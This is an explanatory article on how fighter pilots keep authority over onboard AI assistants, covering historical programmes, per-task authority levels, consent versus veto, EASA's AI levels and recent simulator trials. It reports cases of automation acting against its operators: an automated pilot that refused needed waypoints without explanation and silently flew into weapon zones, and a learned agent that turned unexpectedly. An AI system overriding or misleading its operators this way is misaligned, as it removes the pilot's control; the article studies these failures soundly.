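# Keeping pilots in control of an onboard AI assistant in combat aircraft

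## What an onboard AI assistant does for a fighter pilot

An onboard AI assistant is software aboard a crewed combat aircraft that assesses the situation, advises the pilot and may carry out some tasks itself, while the pilot stays in command. The need is clearest in a single-seat fighter, where one person flies the aircraft, reads the radar and other sensors, manages the weapons and defences, and may soon direct drones as well. The US Air Force has ordered two designs for such drones into production, under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and plans to own at least 500 by 2032. Pilots of the single-seat F-22 are expected to control them first. How many drones each pilot will handle is still unclear. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) mentions past proposals ranging from three to eight.

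On 1 December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in real time. Cropsey warned that once the service connects all the sensors, "we risk drowning people in the data". That warning is a senior official's judgement about a force that does not exist yet, so it carries less weight than a measurement would. Cropsey wants technology that makes sense of the data and leaves the pilot with a decision about as intuitive as touching a phone screen. McDaniel made a similar complaint in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force laboratory paper from the early years of digital cockpits. Each control in the older F-4 did one thing, McDaniel pointed out, whereas the pilot of a newer fighter has to step through menus, in a faster aircraft and with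 less time to do it.

Better displays are one way to help pilots handle the data they receive. In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled a helmet display that should turn fighter pilots into "one-person command centers", as Sampson reported in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026). A display arranges the data, but the pilot still has to work out what they mean. An assistant also does part of that interpretation.

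### Recommending, suggesting, acting

An onboard assistant can recommend a reconfiguration, suggest a mode change or act on its own. All three appear in a mission script from the Cognitive Cockpit, a British research project that Taylor, Brown and Dickson described in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, presented at a NATO symposium in 2002. In the script, a lone fighter is leaving its target at low level when two unforeseen surface-to-air missile threats appear.

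A reconfiguration changes the aircraft's mission plan or the set-up of its systems. In the script, a missile explodes close to the fighter. Fuel leaks, a pressurisation failure limits the aircraft to 20,000 feet, and the fuel drops below "chicken", air force slang for the minimum needed to get home. The assistant works out two routes to a diversion airfield and recommends one. The pilot asks by voice for more information on each, chooses the recommended route, and then asks about the pressurisation before starting the climb.

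A mode change switches one system, or the assistant itself, from one operating state to another. For example, when a missile site's radar begins to track the fighter, the assistant names the threat and offers "Option jam". The jammer starts transmitting if the pilot accepts and stays off if the pilot refuses or does nothing.

When a sensor detects an incoming missile, the assistant releases flares and starts an evasive manoeuvre without asking the pilot. Five seconds before impact, the pilot overrides that manoeuvre and flies a last-ditch one by hand.

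These cases differ in subject and in how much time they leave the pilot. The pilot has time to question a route, but in the opening exchange the script packs prompts about jamming, a defensive turn and chaff (strips that confuse radar) into roughly six seconds. Every request for approval takes up some of the attention the assistant is meant to save, so a designer who answers every risk with another prompt will overload the pilot again.

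### Situation awareness, and approving versus supervising

The assistant should protect the pilot's situation awareness. The usual definition, which Taylor and colleagues take from the psychologist Mica Endsley, is perceiving the elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting where they will be in the near future. For a fighter pilot, the elements include threats, weather, the state of the aircraft and which way is up. In one study that Taylor and colleagues cite, most errors of situation awareness were errors of perception, in which people missed or misread information. Spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude, was involved in 20.2 per cent of the US Air Force's most serious mishaps between 1991 and 2000, with 60 deaths. The most common contributor was poor management of attention.

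An assistant can help by pointing out a missile the pilot has not noticed. It can also do harm, because a pilot who hands over a task may stop keeping track of it. How much harm depends partly on whether the pilot approves actions or supervises them.

Under consent, the system displays the action it has ready and waits until the pilot approves it, however long that takes. Under supervision, the pilot watches the system work and steps in when something looks wrong. Veto falls between the two, with the system announcing an action, pausing for a fixed time and going ahead unless the pilot objects. If the pilot is busy and does nothing, an urgent action won't happen under consent, while a wrong one will go ahead under supervision.

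People supervise poorly, and McDaniel supports this with a summary of 45 years of vigilance research and with accidents in which the crew was attending to a fault while the autopilot flew. An L-1011 airliner descended into a Florida swamp while its crew dealt with a faulty warning-light bulb. A Boeing 747 lost power on one engine, rolled and fell 30,000 feet before the crew, who had been attending to the engine, recovered it. Each cockpit held three people, any of whom could have kept watching the instruments, whereas a single-seat fighter has only its pilot. A handful of accidents cannot show how often human supervisors catch a fault, since the flights where they do land normally and nobody investigates them. Still, the accidents make it hard to rely on a watching pilot as a safeguard. McDaniel insists that the pilot give informed consent before an otherwise automatic process can fire a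 weapon.

### From the Pilot's Associate to the Cognitive Cockpit

The idea of a software crew member developed in the United States in the 1980s, when the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a joint programme called the Pilot's Associate. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) dates the programme's establishment to 1985, while *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) dates the collaboration from 1986 through 1992. The two probably define the start differently, since the contractors began building in 1986.

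Pilot's Associate combined several expert systems, which are programs that apply rules engineers have collected from human specialists. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe two assessors (one for the outside situation, one for the aircraft's own systems), two planners and an interface to the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed showed its version in a cockpit simulation. The software identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares, so it already produced all three kinds of output. But it was six times too slow, taking 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of mission. A second successful demonstration followed in November 1989, with faster software and less perfect sensor data, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

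Speed proved an easier problem than coordinating the separate expert systems, which each had their own objective and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers added a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer what the pilot was trying to achieve and fit its advice to that. The software still could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict the geometry that would follow, and the programme's Air Force managers wrote in 1991 that the field lacked methods for verifying systems of this kind. The Pilot's Associate never went into service. The technical evaluator of a 1991 NATO meeting noted in its proceedings, AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), that pilot aids still ran only in laboratory simulations.

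In the same volume, a French participant asked what became of the pilot's creativity. The programme's representative replied that the pilot is in charge, and that if the computer can no longer follow the pilot's intentions, it should give what support it can and otherwise stay silent until it can follow them again. Similarly, aircrew at the 1994 workshop whose proceedings Taylor and Reising edited would accept an electronic crew member if it did not surprise them and left them in charge.

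Some of the results passed to the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme for attack and scout helicopters. It added an interface manager that chose which pages, symbols and map scale each of the two crew members saw, based on what it inferred they were doing. The crew could check that inference on four small buttons on each instrument panel, which showed the current mission context, each crew member's top task and the software's top task. Pressing a button let the pilot correct a wrong entry (Miller, 1999, *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*).

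In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews tried the system in a Boeing simulator. Each crew flew two long missions with the assistant and two with the same advanced sensors and conventional automation but no assistant. Workload on a standard questionnaire averaged 57 points without the assistant and 46 with it, a statistically significant drop. The pilots reported overriding or correcting the interface between "seldom" and "now and then". Occasionally the software wrongly inferred that they meant to react to a threat when they meant to continue past it. The pilots could have switched off any interface function, but all eight left every function on.

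This is the most informative of the early trials because it had a baseline. But it was small, the system's designers ran it, and the figures are pilots' opinions. The pilots rated themselves about half a point more effective with the system on a five-point scale, yet the performance item in the workload questionnaire showed no reliable difference. The simulator version also left out the function that divides tasks between crew and software, so the trial is far more relevant to managing displays than to sharing authority.

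The system first flew on an Apache Longbow in October 1998. Boeing (1999), the prime contractor, still expected further tests before fielding when the system was publicly unveiled the following July. Two months of flights in Arizona included more than 91 sorties. Boeing (1999) stressed that the pilot could accept or reject any action the software suggested, although the software could also start some actions itself when the aircraft met the enemy.

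Britain's Cognitive Cockpit borrowed from the Army's work and gave more attention to the state of the pilot. Behind it was the idea of a "safety net" that would take control from a pilot who had blacked out or become disoriented. Operators were wary of overriding the pilot's authority, which "proved hard to sell", as Taylor and colleagues put it. The project therefore let the pilot agree in advance, task by task, how much the software might do. The team demonstrated the result at Farnborough on 23 March 2001, and a Royal Air Force test pilot flew the scripted mission repeatedly. The designers had made the mission hard enough to defeat an unaided pilot, but Taylor and colleagues report no unaided runs for comparison. The demonstration therefore shows that the parts could work together, but not how much they help.

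### Three modules and eight tasks

The Cognitive Cockpit has three modules, and its design is a simple model of any onboard AI assistant, whatever software the assistant runs.

The situation assessment module monitors the aircraft and its surroundings, and recommends actions. It draws on knowledge that engineers collected from experts in four areas: the progress of the plan, the health of the aircraft's systems, the attack, and defence and re-routing.

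The pilot-monitoring module estimates how well the pilot is coping. It combines physiological signals, such as heart rate and brain activity, with behaviour, the pilot's own ratings and the flight context. A steep descent means something different when the pilot has been staring at a map than when the pilot is looking outside.

The task management module compares the outputs of the other two modules with the mission plan. It tracks which tasks are pending, active and complete, decides what to show the pilot and how insistently, and applies the pilot's agreed limits on what the software may do.

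Between them the modules perform eight tasks, which the scripted mission illustrates:

| Task | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the pilot | Following what the pilot is doing and how well the pilot is coping | The pilot's gaze stays on the failed chaff system while a missile approaches |
| Monitoring the environment | Following the outside world, aircraft systems and incoming data | A radar warning; later, a fuel leak |
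| Monitoring the mission plan | Tracking current and upcoming tasks | Advice to drop the external tanks remains unanswered |
| Replanning the mission | Working out a response to the unexpected | Two routes to a diversion airfield |
| Updating the mission plan | Keeping the plan consistent and current | The climb, new heading and decoy enter the plan |
| Configuring the cockpit | Putting the right information and controls at hand | Route details appear on the display the pilot named |
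| Deciding automation | Choosing which tasks to automate | Electronic countermeasures move from consent to veto |
| Automating tasks | Carrying them out | The aircraft releases flares |

The assistant's other tasks rely on the three monitoring tasks, and the cycle runs throughout the mission, so one monitoring error can cause several others. If the software misjudges which task the pilot is doing, it may show the wrong page, give advice for the wrong plan and misread the pilot's silence, all at once.

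The model was also only partly implemented in software. The team had working decision support for defence and re-routing but still needed expert knowledge for cases where the pilot is impaired. The 2002 paper adds disorientation episodes, which its authors walked through on a storyboard.

### Where things stand at the end of 2026

"AI" in a cockpit now covers very different kinds of software. Rule-based aids, such as the early associates, follow logic that engineers wrote. Learned agents acquire skills such as air combat by practising in simulation, where a reward signal separates good moves from bad. Language-model advisers would answer a pilot's questions in ordinary speech.

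Narrow rule-based functions have been in service for decades. Fly-by-wire controls, for example, intervene when a pilot exceeds the wing's safe angle to the airflow. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites them as software that takes command only when survival requires it. In 2002, Taylor and colleagues listed ground-proximity warning, collision avoidance and automatic protection against high G-forces among the safety systems already in operation. A fielded assistant that performs all eight tasks is much harder to find.

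Machine learning has reached combat in some form. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury, as Seck reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026). This is a commander's endorsement, and the tool may not be aboard the aircraft it protects.

Dassault is testing crew aids that are closer to the original idea. It has flown two AI technologies on the Rafale to support the crew, and *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) describes them as candidates for future upgrades. They are intended for the F5 version of the aircraft, which *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (AirPro News, 2026) places in the 2030s.

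Learned agents that fly are further along than that date suggests. Aerospace America reported that during 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin engineers trained agents to evade missiles and flew them on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points. Piloted flights and autonomy tests have begun on more F-16s that AI agents can fly, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*. Saab is developing agents for crewed and uncrewed aircraft that could be in operational use within months, according to Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Of the eight tasks, though, an agent that dodges a missile is strong on the last one, carrying out an action. Unless someone builds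 the other parts around it, it cannot estimate how the pilot is coping and has no access to the mission plan.

Language-model advisers are the least documented of these systems in fighters, and public flight-test results are hard to find. Their appeal is that pilots could phrase questions however they like. The Pilot's Associate planned for about fifty spoken commands, and in the Cognitive Cockpit's script the pilot uses clipped phrases such as "More info route A". A language model would still have to get the fuel figures right and answer in the few seconds the pilot can spare.

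## Dividing authority between pilot and assistant, task by task

In the Cognitive Cockpit's script, the assistant can respond to the first missile site in several ways, and the pilot has given it different permissions for them. It needs separate approval to start jamming and to launch a decoy, but it can stop jamming on its own. It may only recommend a defensive turn, which the pilot then flies. It releases chaff on its own while stocks are plentiful, but once they run low, it gives the pilot a chance to stop each release.

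Designers set an authority level for each task, which fixes what the assistant may do and what the pilot must approve, because a single setting for the whole assistant would not suit every task. The fighter is flying at 450 knots, between 100 and 300 feet above the ground. If every task were automatic, the software could put the aircraft into a hard turn at that height. If the assistant could only advise, the pilot would have to release chaff by hand while a missile site tracked the aircraft. Even starting and stopping the same jammer call for different settings, presumably because a transmitting jammer gives away the aircraft's position.

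Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of authority in 1978, before any of these cockpits existed, for remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten steps. At step one, the computer gives no help. At steps two to four, it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At step five, it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at step six it allows the human a limited time to veto. At steps seven to nine, it acts first and then informs the human always, only on request, or only if it decides to. At step ten, it acts on its own and ignores the human.

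A single number doesn't show which part of a job the computer is doing. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and allowed a different degree of automation for each. EASA, the European Union's civil aviation safety agency, based its AI levels on that split. In the script's diversion, the assistant gathers and analyses information, and the pilot decides and acts.

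### The six levels of PACT

The Cognitive Cockpit team limited PACT ("pilot authorisation and control of tasks") to three modes (commanded, assisted and automatic), with four levels within the assisted mode. Taylor and colleagues named the four levels using the army's terms for kinds of support, which military users already know.

| Level | What the computer may do | What the pilot keeps | Feedback owed to the pilot |
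|---|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Full authority | None, since the pilot does the task and sees the result |
| 1, at call | Advise, if the pilot asks | Full authority | Advice, on request |
| 2, advisory | Advise unprompted | Accepting the advice, and acting on it | Advice |
| 3, in support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it | Accepting the advice and authorising the action | Advice beforehand, a report on the action, and a warning if it fails |
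| 4, direct support | Act, unless the pilot revokes the action | Revoking the action | A report on the action, and a warning if it fails |
| 5, automatic | Act | Interrupting | Whether the function is on or off, failure warnings, and details of performance only if required |

If the pilot stays silent, the action goes ahead at level 4 and above, but not at level 3 or below. To revoke an action in time, the pilot must hear about it beforehand, yet all the feedback that Taylor and colleagues list for level 4 comes after the action. In their script, however, the assistant announces a level 4 release before making it. A designer who worked from the list alone could give the pilot a veto without the warning needed to use it.

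The pilot gets the least feedback at level 5. This saves the pilot's attention, but leaves the pilot knowing least about the tasks the software does alone.

### The contract

Before flight, the pilot assigns tasks to levels. Taylor and colleagues call each assignment a contract, a word they borrowed from aircrew in cooperative air defence. The software may not go beyond the level the pilot has granted unless the contract provides for a change.

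A level can be the pilot's usual default or one the pilot chooses while planning a particular mission. The pilot can change it in flight, which Taylor and colleagues expected pilots to do with switches on the stick and throttle, a touch screen or a spoken command. The level can also change automatically, under rules the pilot accepted beforehand. Some of these rules depend on the state of the aircraft, and others on the pilot's measured condition. In the script, for example, the fuel leak moves missile-avoidance manoeuvres from level 3 to level 2, so the assistant can still recommend one but only the pilot can use fuel on it.

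For example, chaff release defaults to level 5. When less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains, the contract lets the level fall to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1.

In the middle of the script's first engagement, the assistant displays "Auto Chaff" and releases some. The stock falls below the 30 per cent threshold, and the level drops to 4. The next message is "About to Chaff", and the release goes ahead unless the pilot refuses. The pilot learns from this change in wording that refusal is now possible. At level 2 the pilot would have to act on the assistant's advice, and at level 0 the pilot would also have to notice that chaff was needed.

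Taylor and colleagues don't explain why levels 3 and 1 are missing. The absence of level 1 is easy to understand, because a pilot with a missile inbound has no time to ask for advice. Leaving out level 3 means the assistant never holds back chaff while waiting for the pilot's answer. If both 3 and 4 were possible, two similar prompts would have opposite defaults, and a pilot who mixed them up would either waste chaff or fail to release it when it mattered.

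This arrangement counts as control only if the pilot knows the current level, what the assistant will do at that level if the pilot doesn't respond, roughly how much chaff is left, what happens at 30 per cent, and how to stop a release. The pilot can look up the terms of the contract in the system, but is unlikely to do so between releases.

Chaff is also only one of at least eleven tasks that have their own levels in a script covering ninety seconds. Jamming needs the pilot's approval against the first missile site, so the jammer stays off when the pilot doesn't respond. Some fifteen seconds later, against the second site, jamming is at level 4, and the jammer switches on if the pilot doesn't respond. Flares go out automatically during the first attack, yet the script later gives their setting for that leg of the flight as level 3. Other contingency rules that the script leaves out may explain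 these changes. Even so, the levels are hard to follow when reading the paper, and would be harder for a pilot to follow while dodging missiles.

### Consent, veto and rules agreed on the ground

At level 3 the assistant needs the pilot's consent to act, and at level 4 it acts unless the pilot vetoes the action. The two levels give different results only when the pilot doesn't answer, so the choice between them depends on whether acting or not acting would be worse in that case.

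A little arithmetic helps. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant's proposal is right, *M* the cost of missing a right action, and *W* the cost of carrying out a wrong one. When the pilot is silent, consent costs *qM* on average and veto costs (1 − *q*)*W*. Veto is therefore the better setting when

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*W*.

If the assistant is right nine times out of ten, a pilot veto is the better choice unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. Wasting a bundle of chaff does little harm compared with losing an aircraft, so chaff belongs at level 4 or 5. Each wasted bundle matters more as the stock runs down, so there is good reason to give the pilot a say when less than 30 per cent remains. Firing a missile at the wrong aircraft does extreme harm, so McDaniel's demand for informed consent before weapons release is consistent with the same reasoning.

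The more often the pilot is silent, the more harm the wrong setting can do, but the frequency of silence does not affect which setting is better. *q* has to be the assistant's accuracy at the moments when the pilot is silent. These are likely to be the busiest and strangest moments of the flight, when the software may well be least accurate. An accuracy figure from routine flying would make veto look safer than it is.

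Veto also requires a pause long enough for the pilot to read the message, judge it and cancel the action. If the pause is shorter, the assistant is in effect acting automatically and only notifying the pilot. Neither the Cognitive Cockpit demonstration nor the newer simulator trials described below compared consent with veto directly, so for now the choice between them rests more on reasoning like this than on measurement.

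Taylor and colleagues make the stronger claim that the contract as a whole lets the pilot keep "authority and executive control". That would mean a pilot who agreed to a rule on the ground is in control when the rule takes effect in the air. The claim has some merit, because a pilot in a briefing room has time to think and will probably choose better than the same pilot with a missile six seconds away. Without the rule, the pilot may make no decision at all in those six seconds.

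But the pilot chose a rule for situations imagined in advance, and controlling the rule is different from controlling what happens when the assistant applies it. At level 5 the pilot can still interrupt. This is very useful during an evasive manoeuvre, which lasts several seconds and which the scripted pilot does interrupt, but much less useful for chaff, because the pilot can only stop the next release. So I would accept that the pilot controls the policy, but not automatically that the pilot controls each action taken under it.

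 Whether the pilot controls a particular release depends on remembering the rule and having time to stop it.

The claim weakens further when the software has learned its behaviour. Chaff release does one thing, so the pilot knows what the agreement covers, but a learned agent can carry out an agreed task in a way nobody expected. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, describes the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of the US Air Force's new combat drones. The agent had to hold an altitude and speed inside an area on the map and choose which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search, the test pilot supervising it, commanded a heading planned in advance.

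Search argues that current manuals teach operators only to approve or veto actions that follow from pre-programmed rules, whereas an agent's behaviour can be both correct and unexpected. The drone was uncrewed, but a pilot inside a crewed fighter would face the same difficulty. The instruction "Stay in this area" sets the task but not the direction of each turn. A contract for a learned function would have to limit its behaviour as well as set its level of authority.

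### EASA's levels beside PACT

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. Its AI levels depend on how much of that authority the human gives up. At level 1A the AI helps to gather and analyse information, and at 1B it helps with decisions. At 2A (cooperation) the AI carries out actions under the direction of a human, who can check every decision and keeps full authority. At 2B (collaboration) the AI takes some decisions itself and the human has partial authority. At 3A the human can step in only in response to an alert, and at 3B no human is involved.

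PACT's "at call" and "advisory" match 1B, and "in support" matches 2A, because the pilot decides and the software acts. "Direct support" is harder to place. The pilot can stop every action, which suggests 2A, but the software does not need approval, which gives it some authority under EASA's definition and suggests 2B. "Automatic" could be 2B or 3A, depending on how closely the pilot can follow the task. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so a developer could not use the pilot's veto to classify "direct support" as 2A.

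The two schemes also differ in scope: a PACT level applies to one task and can change within seconds, while an EASA level applies to the whole AI system, never changes in operation, and reflects the most the system can do. The EASA level helps determine how much evidence the developer has to produce. An assistant that collaborates on one task and advises on ten others is therefore a 2B system. That classification is sensible for approval, but a pilot can't use it to tell who is handling a particular task, such as releasing chaff.

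EASA calls the full set of tasks that the software could ever have the "allocation scheme", and the tasks it has now the "allocation pattern". The pattern is predefined at Level 2A but can change in real time at Level 2B. EASA says the human and the AI should never hold the same task at once. In its example of a descent, the AI manages speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles.

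EASA regulates civil aviation, so its guidance does not bind fighter designers. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened for comment a proposed third issue that would extend the guidance to level 3. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and called for a workable role with training, alerts, override and recovery.

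### Four ways to share an aircraft

An experiment at Georgia Tech tested several such roles with 27 participants. Each sat in a simulated aircraft cabin off San Diego and played a surveillance analyst while an automated pilot flew. They had to find enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels, get close enough to classify them, and stay out of range of the enemy's weapons. Each participant worked with four versions of the automated pilot at two task loads, in a balanced order. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues describe how each version divided authority in *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*.

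| Mode | Authority over navigation | Responsibility for avoiding enemy weapons | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Human | Human | Neutral |
| Search optimisation | Human, who can request suggestions | Human | Neutral |
| Collaborative | Shared, and the automated pilot can refuse a waypoint | Human | Negative |
| Collision avoidance | Human, with automatic steering around weapon zones | Shared | Clear favourite |

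In the collaborative mode, the human was responsible for keeping the aircraft out of danger, but the automated pilot could refuse the waypoint needed to do so. Participants complained mainly that it gave no explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of their dislike came from the mismatch between the human's responsibility and authority. Any scheme that divides authority task by task can create the same mismatch if the pilot is responsible for an outcome and the software controls part of what produces it.

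The favourite mode used a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that keeps a system inside a safe region. Let *h* be the aircraft's margin from a weapon zone, positive outside the zone and zero at its edge. The automated pilot flies the command closest to the one it would otherwise follow, provided that, in the simplest form of the rule,

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The margin can shrink no faster than *α* times its current size, so the aircraft's maximum rate of approach falls as it nears the edge. It never crosses the edge as long as some command satisfies the rule.

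Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues compared the collision avoidance mode with the waypoint mode in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. Under low load, participants took almost no damage in either mode. Under high load, damage rose in the waypoint mode but mostly stayed low with collision avoidance, although missions took longer. Performance also varied less between participants with collision avoidance. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the middle half spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 in the waypoint mode.

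Sometimes the ships made it impossible for any command to satisfy the rule. The automated pilot then flew on into the weapon zone without giving a warning, and participants took damage unless they noticed and rerouted the aircraft by hand.

They may not have been aware enough of the situation to notice. Under high load, 70.3 per cent answered a situation awareness question correctly in the waypoint mode, compared with 44.4 per cent with collision avoidance. Those percentages are consistent with 19 and 12 people out of 27. There was no such difference under low load.

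The drop is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment measured awareness in each condition with one pass-or-fail question, and the questions differed. After the high-load waypoint run, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared. After the high-load collision avoidance run, they had to pick the least populated quarter of the search area, which may be harder. Agbeyibor and colleagues give no significance test for the gap of seven people. The participants had an average age of 23 and were not fighter pilots. The direction of the drop is still believable, since the paper cites a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris in which full automation caused more problems than partial automation, and partial automation more than manual control.

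Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the operator's display just as much in both modes. If the drop is real, they were still looking at the ships but taking in less. That would make it harder to divide tasks neatly in a contract, because a pilot who hands over one task (staying out of weapon range) may also lose track of information needed for others (where the ships are).

### Shifting control during the mission

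The same laboratory then tried to remove the delay the barrier caused. In *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) let *α* vary with the operator's gaze. While the operator looked at the display, *α* rose to as much as a hundred times its starting value, and the aircraft could approach weapon zones faster. When the operator looked away, *α* fell. Among 21 participants, five of them licensed pilots, the average mission took 229 seconds in the waypoint mode, 367 with a fixed barrier and 241 with the adjustable one. Both barriers prevented almost all damage.

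That is a large saving, but it depends on assuming that an operator who looks at the display understands it, which the earlier experiment gives reason to doubt. The follow-up did not resolve this doubt, because Jimenez Cortes and colleagues report workload, gaze, damage and time but no test of awareness. Participants also had no cue showing whether the fixed or the adjustable barrier was active. The researchers left it out to avoid influencing participants' strategy, which is reasonable in an experiment. In a cockpit, without such a cue, a glance out of the window would change how the aircraft flew without the pilot knowing.

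Another approach is for the assistant to ask the pilot before taking over a task. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*. Participants in a simulated Rafale had to strike ground targets, refuel and avoid missile sites. They flew with no assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on themselves, and with an AI that offered to take over altitude and heading. The pilot could accept or reject each offer, so the AI worked under control by consent.

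| Measure | No assistance | Autopilot chosen by the pilot | AI offers to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Most of the improvement in strikes came with the ordinary autopilot. The AI's offers added about four percentage points, which may be a single strike. Paul and colleagues report no significance tests and do not give the number of participants, but most of their averages are multiples of one-eighth, which would fit eight flights per condition, for example four people flying each condition twice. The mission scenario stayed the same, and if the sessions ran in the order listed, the AI condition always came last, so practice could explain part of its lead.

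Paul and colleagues would delegate fast physical tasks, such as following a path, to the AI and leave the human to set goals, weigh trade-offs and interpret the situation. They also foresee letting the AI take control without offering first when time is short, though their trial did not test this. A pilot using that version would need to know before an emergency which tasks the AI could take over and how to take them back.

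## Recommending a reconfiguration or mode change and getting the pilot's approval

When an assistant needs the pilot's consent before it acts, the pilot joins the process only after the software has detected a problem, worked out a cause, drawn up options and dropped some of them. The pilot then approves or refuses the remaining options, usually without seeing the ones the software dropped.

Pilots go through much the same steps when they decide alone. Many airlines teach a sequence called FOR-DEC, short for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI recommendation disrupts this order. The software has already processed the facts, options and risks, so the pilot starts from an answer and works backwards to look for reasons against it.

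### One recommendation, step by step

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A single-seat fighter is heading for a target with its radar silent to avoid giving away its position. A wingman is flying some miles to one side. A self-test finds that part of the fighter's radar antenna has failed. Seconds later the warning receiver, which detects other radars, picks up one that was not in the briefing.

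The assistant has to detect both events. If it misses one, the pilot sees the same normal display as when nothing is wrong. False alarms are also possible. Bennett, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Creating a Tactical Pilot's Assistant for Combat Operations in Contested Denied Environments*, expect adversaries to tamper with data in real time, and note that the aircraft's own systems may not indicate how credible the data are. A fake radar signal could start the whole cycle, and every later step could then work correctly even though the threat doesn't exist.

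The assistant then diagnoses the situation. Some of the antenna's elements may have failed permanently, or the antenna may be overheating, in which case the rest will soon fail too. The new radar may still be searching, or it may already have found the fighter, and the assistant estimates a 35 per cent probability that it has. All the later calculations use this number, though the pilot may never see it.

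The assistant then generates options. The fighter could stay silent and rely on its infrared sensor and warning receiver, transmit with the working part of the antenna, or turn away and give up the target. Alternatively, the wingman could transmit and share the radar picture by data link. A rule-based planner produces only the kinds of option its engineers thought of. A language model can propose others, but less dependably. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and found that they omitted steps across repeated runs and deviated from the particular aircraft's requirements where these differed from general knowledge. An option from a language model can therefore lack a step even if it looks complete on the display.

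Before ranking the options, the assistant discards any that break a limit. Suppose one rule requires the wingman's last position report to be less than ten seconds old. If the report is twelve seconds old, the assistant drops the wingman option without telling the pilot, who may have just spoken to the wingman and know exactly where the other aircraft is.

A missing option is the hardest failure for a pilot to catch, because it leaves nothing on the display to question. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a similar case from an experiment with airline pilots. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms ahead, the computer's default limits allowed no turbulence and no precipitation. It suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells, because it treated the weather forecast as certain.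 When a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer suggested a more sensible route to the west. The default limits had excluded that route, even though they looked more cautious.

The assistant ranks the three remaining options. In the table, losing the aircraft has a penalty of 100. Staying silent is dangerous if the other radar has already found the fighter, because the pilot may get little warning of an attack. Transmitting has its highest penalty if the other radar has not found the fighter, because the fighter then reveals its presence.

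| Option | Cost if the radar has found the fighter | Cost if it has not | Average cost at 35% | Average cost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 40 | 2 | 15.3 | 17.2 |
| Transmit with the working part | 10 | 20 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| Turn away | 18 | 18 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the radar has found the fighter, the average loss from staying silent is 40*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and the average loss from transmitting is 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 0.375. The assistant recommends silence below that value and transmitting above it. It probably can't estimate *p* to within five percentage points from a few seconds of radar signals, so the order of the first two options is close to arbitrary.

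The flip itself does little harm on average, because options swap places only when they are nearly equal. If the true probability is 40 per cent and the assistant used 35, the pilot ends up with an average cost of 17.2 instead of 16.0. Suppose the wingman option has a cost of 12 if the radar has found the fighter and 8 if it has not. Its average cost is then 9.4 at 35 per cent and 9.6 at 40, well below that of any option on the display. The rule about old position reports removes this option, which does about five times as much harm as the wrong probability.

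The assistant now presents the list and waits for approval. If it revises its estimate from 35 to 40 per cent while the pilot is reading, the top two options swap, and a press meant for "stay silent" switches the radar on. The software can prevent this by freezing the list while the pilot responds, or by tying the approval to a named option and asking again if the order has changed. Freezing the list risks an approval based on old information, while asking again takes time.

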